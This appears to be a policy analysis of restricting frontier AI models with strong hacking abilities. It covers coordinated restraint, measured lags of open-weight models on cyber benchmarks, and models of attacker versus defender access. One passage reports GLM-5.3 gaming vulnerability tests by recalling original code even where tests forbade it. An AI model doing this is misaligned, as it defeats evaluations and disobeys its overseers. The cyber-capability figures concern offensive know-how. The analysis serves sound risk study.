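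Safeguards change this incentive by letting a developer sell the coding ability while blocking most of the hacking, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and OpenAI did with Sol. A company then loses fewer sales by withholding the dangerous abilities, which probably explains why neither company withheld a whole general-purpose model from the public for long after April. This also gives companies a reason to be optimistic about how well their safeguards work.

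### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can make a bad release without being greedy. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people or organisations all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action alone. If each acts on its own judgement, the group will act too often, because whoever is most optimistic about the results decides for the group.

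Using the earlier numbers, suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each of five well-meaning developers has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them makes this mistake. If they followed a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong for the release to go ahead, which happens in only about 6% of cases.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore argued for a principle of conformity, under which each member of such a group gives some weight to the others' judgement. A developer convinced that its model is safe should ask why four others with similar models have held back. This reasoning is weaker if the others held back for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, which critics suspected in Anthropic's case. It is also weaker if all the developers rely on the same flawed test, because they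 would then make the same mistakes and deferring to each other would correct few of them.

The curse applies differently to restricted access. Giving a model to 50 defenders is a smaller step than giving it to everyone, and the developer can reverse it if it turns out badly. A developer that thinks its rivals are too cautious can therefore give its model to a limited group without imposing on those rivals all the consequences of a full release.

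### Did Anthropic set an example?

Several developments in 2026 fit the view that a refusal can establish a norm. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that AI companies began limiting their most powerful models to vetted users in April. Besides GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of the risk of biological misuse. It went on to restrict each of its specialised hacking models in the table.

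But OpenAI had planned to restrict access before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would set up a trusted-partner system so that only known groups could use its latest models for security work. It was already preparing for every new model to reach its "High" level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's decision may have made restricted access more normal, but it wasn't why OpenAI first adopted it, and it didn't stop OpenAI from selling GPT-5.5 to the public.

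Anthropic had a larger effect through the US government. Many commentators linked the announcement of Mythos Preview to the executive order of 2 June, which asked developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The order was a common influence on rival developers' decisions.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an earlier test of whether others hold back a model when one developer does. OpenAI announced the model in February but published only a small version, saying people might use the full one to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released bigger versions over the following months. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version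 of the full-size model. OpenAI released the full original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Both sides can cite this history. An example and a conversation persuaded Leahy to hold back, but persuading one person was not enough to prevent the August release. OpenAI gained about six months before a copy of the full-size model appeared. GPT-2 was much easier to copy than Mythos Preview, because OpenAI had described how it worked and the two graduates needed only about $50,000 worth of computing. Far fewer organisations can train a model of the Mythos class, which makes an agreement among them more practical than one would have been in 2019.

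### Joint restraint through Washington

The unilateralist's curse and the arithmetic both suggest that restraint works best when developers decide together. But competitors that privately agree to hold back products may violate competition law, and each has a reason to break the agreement. A government can solve both problems by making the same request of every developer.

The June order did this on a voluntary basis. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the government asked for access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers gave them to anyone else, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A classified test determines which models qualify, and officials help choose the first outside users. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

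The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days later. OpenAI began its next release, GPT-5.6, on 26 June as a limited preview at the government's request, and shared the participants' names with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of participants at around 20 companies. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved the limited return of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

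Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, whereas Anthropic had disputed the order against it but had to comply. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls worked as an implicit threat and that the arrangement amounts to licensing. The threat plausibly explains why OpenAI cooperated, since Altman had said publicly that he wanted a general launch.

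This was a kind of joint restraint, but it was brief. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for about 18 days. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available 13 days after its preview, once the administration had cleared the model on 8 July. On 18 July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that power over access was shifting from the AI companies to the government.

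Developers still had no public rules on what would trigger a restriction. The administration completed a fuller framework in August but kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Secrecy makes a common rule less useful, because a company is more likely to wait if it can see that its competitors must wait too.

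The heads of the leading companies also proposed to coordinate. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating on speed would affect releases far more, but neither company could do it alone.

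On 29 September, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. At a later meeting with officials, they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories include Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, so the accord covers the companies whose models' hacking abilities are least well documented. But the commitments mainly concern models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, and none requires a company to withhold a model because customers might misuse it.

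Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding rules. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies repeated the call and pointed to their own pauses in testing and releasing models. The arithmetic above helps explain their support, because a company that is willing to wait loses less if its rivals have to wait too. They may also benefit because, as The Decoder points out, compulsory testing would favour large, well-funded companies over smaller competitors.

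By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would replace five separate decisions with one, at least for American companies. In the earlier example, this would lower the chance of a release from 67% towards the chance that the regulator makes a mistake.

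The existing arrangements affect only companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. A person familiar with the talks on the August framework told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. American companies that keep their models on their own servers can therefore hold back together for weeks at a time, but the arrangements do not bind a foreign developer that publishes a comparable model for download.

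## How soon do downloadable models catch up?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag varies by task and seems to be longer for whole attacks on a network than for separate tasks. Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working browser attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview.

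### Measuring a lag

A lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in another group of models, here the open-weight ones. Testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored as high as the open one, and subtract the release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

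If an open model from June solves as many tasks as a closed model from February, it is four months behind. The match is approximate because the leading companies release a stronger model no more often than every month or two.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, six months after its staff began using the model, and less than three months after the public could first use a model of that class, Fable 5.

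Safeguards can distort the comparison too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Counting refusals as failures would understate how far the open model is behind. Government testers avoid this by using versions of the closed models without the outer filters found in the public versions.

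### AISI's July study

AISI published its first analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2, from June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April.

The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does. The easiest are meant for a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest, of which there are only eight, for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI found the same matches with its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens.

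The second part used cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at release. V4-Pro's lag on this network was therefore longer than the "4 to 7 months" in AISI's headline.

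GLM-5.2 lags further behind closed models on the ranges than on the separate tasks, so no single older closed model matches it on both. This suggests that it is weaker at sustained work than at separate tasks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

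AISI compares these lags with the six to ten months it measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The shorter lag is encouraging for open developers, but two models are little evidence of a trend. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than the study suggests.

The models differed much more in cost than in ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

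For the price of one range run with Opus, someone could therefore buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro. If a cheap model has a 3% chance of finishing an attack, 71 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of finishing at least once. But repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never get past, and on a real network, dozens of failed attempts would probably alert somebody.

### Hacking and general ability

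CAISI, the US government's testing body, also examined GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, which makes the lag four months, but that its general ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months.

CAISI combined many tests using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The probability that a model solves a task is:

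p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI scales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points stronger solves about 91% of them.

The general score covers mathematics, science and software engineering as well as hacking. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models on the mathematics tests, where every model scored near the maximum. It was far behind them on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, scoring 41.7 compared with 80.1 for Mythos Preview.

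A lag can look shorter on public tests because the tests may have leaked into a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own software test, which could not have leaked. The hacking tests in CAISI's assessment are public, so its four-month figure might be too short for the same reason. AISI got the same figure with its own narrow tasks, which makes a large error less likely.

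| Open model | Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined hacking score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
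| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined general score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

All the closed models in the table came out before Mythos Preview. In July, the best open model was still well short of the level reached in the April jump. It scored 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its lags did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

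### One success in ten for Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same round. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the model can run arbitrary code. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

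On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6, a February model, had averaged 16, so by average steps Kimi K3 was five to six months behind. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, so by first complete attack Kimi K3 was less than four months behind.

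The longer estimate is more reliable because it uses the average number of steps across all ten attempts. The shorter one relies on a single success in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Attackers can also use several open models together. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports a test on ten practice systems in which V4-Pro was weaker than the older GLM-5.1 when each worked alone. But V4-Pro approached the systems differently, so the two models together could do more than GLM-5.1 by itself. Measuring the lag one model at a time may therefore understate what a determined group can do with open models.

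### Did GLM-5.3 reach Mythos Preview's level?

On 29 September, Anthropic said that models with capabilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". It based this on tests of GLM-5.3, which *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes. Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of a free product from Z.ai, its competitor, but it was also admitting that its own lead had lasted less than five months.

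The best evidence comes from ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily explain a difference of six. GLM-5.3 is further behind the leading closed models on other tests, but most of those tests compare it with newer models than Mythos Preview.

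| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Attacks built in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
| Long attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | Irregular |

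CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's figures and notes that nobody had independently verified them. They fit the other results fairly well. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although different testers ran the two models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

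GLM-5.3 is newer than Mythos Preview, so its training data could have included more of the answers to old public tests, and memory may have helped it more. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests in which Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, which could point it to the altered part. It kept doing this in separate tests that expressly forbade it.

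Recalled code cannot explain all of GLM-5.3's results. Working with Anthropic's researchers, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. It also got full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two already published flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in usage fees.

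The claim is weaker for whole attacks. Irregular called GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model, and compared them with a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that Astra's nine out of ten came from a slightly different set of scenarios. The gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

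GLM-5.3 therefore reached, or very nearly reached, Mythos Preview's level at turning known browser flaws into attacks. There is no comparable evidence that it did so for attacks on networks. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months in hacking overall. Four months before August is April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI was finishing GPT-5.5.

This came sooner than most people had forecast in the spring. Even Anthropic's red team had expected models this capable to be widely available no earlier than late November.

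### Vals AI's two networks

Two tests from November suggest that open models had almost caught up on some kinds of attack. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the first, which Mediafax describes based on Wired's report. Vals built two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network and use that to reach another organisation's.

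A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for vetted Daybreak customers met an average of about 81% of the objectives across the two networks, and a DeepSeek open-weight model met 73%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. On the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68%). If the averages weight both networks equally, OpenAI's model met about 75% of the objectives on the easier network and DeepSeek's met about 78%. The open model was therefore roughly level on the simpler attack and 19 points behind on the longer one, the same pattern that AISI found in July.

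Each attempt cost between $17 and $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks the low price is a good reason for defenders to test their own systems with open models.

The experiment doesn't give a lag in months, because Vals compared DeepSeek with a current closed model rather than a series of older ones. It also covered only two networks. Counting objectives somewhat overstates the weaker model's ability, since a model that gets two-thirds of the way through an attack may never reach the target data.

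In the second test, by the Israeli company A Security, models looked for flaws in web applications. The company had built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, and four other closed models from OpenAI, xAI and Google did worse. DeepSeek cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

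On this test, open models had no lag. But each model worked through the same 100 leads, so it didn't have to decide where to look. AISLE gave its small models the same head start. The test also left out the strongest closed models, such as Astra and Mythos 5. And if A Security used the public version of Sol, refusals may have lowered Sol's score.

### How the capability spreads

Open-weight developers can catch up in four ways: developing the capability independently, training on a stronger model's outputs, stealing or gaining access to that model, and using published methods. Withholding a model interferes mainly with training on its outputs.

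Independent development is the best-documented way for downloadable models to catch up. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it with more reinforcement learning in longer and more varied environments. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2 scored between 21% and 24% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3, released two months later, scored 54%, although the scores come from different testers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro, also open-weight, came close to 54% after similar training.

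GLM-5.3 also offers evidence on whether Mythos Preview improved because of agentic training or because of its size. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so their scores suggest that agentic training alone can more than double a model's score at building attacks. Z.ai didn't need Mythos Preview to achieve this, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by withholding that model.

The second way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This takes a great many outputs, so restricting access to about 50 monitored organisations should block most distillation.

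In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, but said that such copies do not replicate the full performance of the original. Lebovic replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this was no longer consistently true, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. In June, Axios covered security researchers' concerns about GLM-5.2 in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Some researchers suspected that Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

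If the suspicion is right, the copied models were available to anyone who paid. A developer that withholds its best hacking model but sells a slightly weaker one still gives copiers a model to learn from. Safeguards on public models further limit what copiers can learn. For example, someone who tries to collect hacking answers from Fable 5 mostly gets answers from the older Opus 4.8. But they can still collect Fable 5's answers to ordinary programming tasks, and skill at those seems to carry over to hacking.

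Theft would be the fastest way to catch up, because someone who copied a model's parameters would have the same model within days. Withholding a model does not prevent theft, because the parameters sit on the developer's servers however many customers the model has, so only the developer's own security can protect them. Unauthorised use is less serious, since intruders can use the model only until somebody notices. Restricting access leaves outsiders fewer accounts and suppliers to get in through, though it did not keep everyone out of Mythos Preview.

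The spread of training methods is the hardest to stop, because many developers publish theirs, as Xiaomi and DeepSeek did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai scaled up the training recipe it had used for GLM-5.2 and names the reinforcement learning technique involved. A developer that withholds a model can also keep its methods secret, as Anthropic did with the details of Mythos Preview's training, but it can't stop others from publishing theirs. By announcing the model, Anthropic also let every competitor know that the capability was within reach.

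Once one open developer has caught up, the others hardly need any of this. They can download the finished model and continue training it.

### Half as capable, or a few months late

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability with the growth curve that AISI fitted to the best models. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every D months and open models follow the same curve L months later, then at any moment:

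open horizon = closed horizon × 2^(−L/D)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as open models can if open models lag by four months (2^(4/4.7)), and about 2.8 times as long if they lag by seven. The table assumes, for illustration, that the best closed model starts with a time horizon of eight hours.

| Lag | Open models' horizon at that moment | When open models reach eight hours | Best closed model's horizon by then |
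|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.4 hours | 4 months later | 14 hours |
| 7 months | 2.8 hours | 7 months later | 22 hours |
| 10 months | 1.8 hours | 10 months later | 35 hours |

With a constant lag, the ratio between the two groups stays the same while the gap in hours grows. In the first row, the gap is 3.6 hours at the start and over six hours four months later. An American company can therefore truthfully say that its lead is growing, even though a particular dangerous capability still becomes downloadable after the same delay. If closed models had a shorter doubling time and the lag stayed at four months, open models would be further behind in task length, but they could still do eight-hour tasks four months after closed models did.

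The two ways of looking at the lag are useful for different questions. In a contest between an attacker with an open model and a defender with the newest closed one, the ratio matters. But old software doesn't get harder to attack when better models appear, so an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, joshuasaxe181906 argues that GLM-5.2 was already good enough. In this view, attackers who wanted a capable hacking agent before June had to use a company's service, where they risked being watched. With GLM-5.2 they could run one privately, and the essay predicts a black market in access to such models.

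The calculation assumes smooth growth, but capability jumped in April. Epoch AI's estimate implies that, on the old trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, and open models four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 reached that level in August 2026, at least for building browser attacks. On that task, an open model caught up within the usual lag, roughly seven to ten months earlier than the old trend implied.

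If that pattern holds, a downloadable model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. It may take longer if Astra's abilities depend on a very large base model, because open-weight developers with less computing power could copy the training and still fall short. Downloadable models are likely to manage single exploits before whole attacks on networks, as happened with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

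## When does a delay help defenders more than attackers?

Withholding Mythos Preview could only delay the spread of its abilities, since by late August anyone could download a model that built browser attacks almost as often. The usefulness of such a delay depends on who has to wait. If criminals soon find another model while most companies are still waiting for access to the original, the restriction holds back defenders more than attackers.

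### Marginal risk

A model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, even if its test scores are alarming. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use "marginal risk" to mean the extent to which open-weight models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. They judged this risk low then for automated searches for software flaws, but expected it to change as models and defences improved.

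*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of a method for assessing the risk of a release. An assessor names a specific threat, identifies the existing risk and defences, and then estimates how much risk the release would add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. The assessor must also state the assumptions and uncertainties.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines a similar question about publishing AI research. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, so it helps those of middling ability most. Defenders benefit if a remedy exists and is easy to spread. Software tends to meet both conditions, because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and many programs update themselves.

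Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that their own field works the same way. A hacking model is a mixed case because programmers can repair each flaw it finds, but it can find flaws in thousands of programs, and each program's owners have to act.

They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher used it, everyone would publish. They said researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a good rule for deciding how to behave, but a developer estimating how much time its own restriction will gain has to take its rivals' releases into account.

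### Three groups and four policies

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns these considerations into a mathematical model with three groups. Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. They might steal its parameters, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Dispersed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection but have no special access.

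The well-resourced attackers and the dispersed defenders each find substitutes at a constant yearly rate, λ, so their average wait is 1/λ years. A rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. The rates for separate routes add up. If attackers would find a substitute through distillation at a rate of 0.5 and through all other routes at 1.5, blocking distillation lengthens their average wait from six months to eight. In the model, opportunistic attackers have no such rate, and their misuse is an ongoing harm that increases when access becomes easy.

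A substitute model only has to be good enough for a particular task, so GLM-5.3 may replace Mythos Preview for browser attacks but not for attacks on whole networks.

The developer chooses one of four release policies:

| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users whom the developer accepts, on its own servers |
| Defender window | Selected defenders first, then everyone as a download with safeguards |
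| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone at once, with few safeguards |

In Commey's model, the defender window always ends with the AI being released for download, after which nobody can recall it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose between exactly the options in Commey's model in 2026, because both kept even their public AI models of this class on their own servers.

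Each policy's score is its yearly benefits minus its yearly harm, with later years counting for less, minus a one-off cost for irreversible losses. Harm depends on the gap between attackers and defenders:

gap = starting gap + attackers' gain − defenders' gain

Each side benefits only once it has the model or a substitute. Defenders benefit more when more of them take part, because together they cover more software. Each increase in the gap between the two sides also does more harm than the one before.

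### When restriction favours well-resourced attackers

Attackers and defenders get a model on the same day if its developer releases it to everyone, but if the developer restricts it, each group has to wait until it finds a substitute. The group that finds one faster gets the capability first. Restriction therefore gives well-resourced attackers earlier access than dispersed defenders if, and only if, the attackers find substitutes faster.

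Commey measures access in discounted years, which means that a year of access counts for less the later it comes. With a discount rate ρ, a group's expected access under restriction is:

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

A group's discounted access, A, rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes, so the group with the higher rate always gets more access. In the paper's main example, ρ is 0.35, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 and defenders at 0.70. Attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, whereas immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Restriction therefore takes more access from defenders (0.95 discounted years) than from attackers (0.77).

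Nobody has measured the real rates. Open-weight models should bring them closer together, because attackers and defenders can download such a model on the same day. But running one can take a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a well-funded criminal group can rent more easily than a small hospital can.

Safeguards can also slow defenders down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Commey reports that these models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team instead analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. We can't tell from one incident how often defenders have this problem.

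### Why this does not justify release

The access result leaves out opportunistic attackers. The table compares what each group would have after a year at the main example's rates, assuming opportunistic attackers find almost no substitutes.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute under restriction | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Dispersed defenders | 50% | 50 points |
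| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Almost 100 points |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps well-resourced attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release is worthwhile depends on how much damage the opportunistic attackers would do and how much the extra defenders would prevent.

The withheld model may also be more useful to one side. In one of Commey's counterexamples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, releasing it adds slightly more capability for attackers than for defenders. The factor of five is arbitrary, but Mythos Preview is plausibly more useful for attack, since its largest gains were in exploit development.

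The case for release is stronger when the main worry is a state that already has an equally good model. Restricting the model doesn't reduce that state's hacking ability, and it may leave other countries' defenders without a useful tool. Even then, the benefits of release have to outweigh the extra opportunistic misuse and any irreversible losses.

### The chance of a useful head start

Selected defenders benefit from early access only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability of this as:

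P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which well-resourced attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose that attackers take six months on average (λ = 2) and the window lasts six months (τ = 0.5).

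| Defenders' average time | μ | Defenders finish first | Attackers finish first | Neither finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 12 months | 1 | 26% | 52% | 22% |

The six-month figure and the deployment rates are illustrative assumptions. Six months is within the range of lags that testers have measured for open-weight models, but attackers may need more or less time to obtain and use a substitute.

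Defenders' deployment speed matters more here than the length of the window. Doubling the window to a year raises the fast defenders' chance from 63% to 67% and the slow defenders' from 26% to 32%. Even an unlimited window would give the slow defenders only 33%, because attackers usually find a substitute first. Cutting the slow defenders' average deployment time from twelve months to three raises their chance by 37 points with the window unchanged.

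If many organisations work at the same speed, P is also the share expected to finish in time. When P is 63%, more than a third are expected not to finish in time, and an attacker can choose targets from that group.

Landolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about deployment by following a flaw week by week. In their game, attackers have to discover the flaw and build an attack. Defenders have to discover it, write a repair, test it and ship it, and then wait while users install it. The authors had a panel of five AI-simulated experts estimate each side's weekly chance of completing each step. Dividing one by each chance and adding up the results gives the average time for a single flaw, if attackers do not learn from the repair itself:

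| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers can exploit the flaw after | Defenders ship a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attackers' lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving the model only to defenders puts them ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders are protected by having a more capable model than attackers, not by both sides having better models. They also find that writing and testing repairs faster has the largest effect on the defenders' results.

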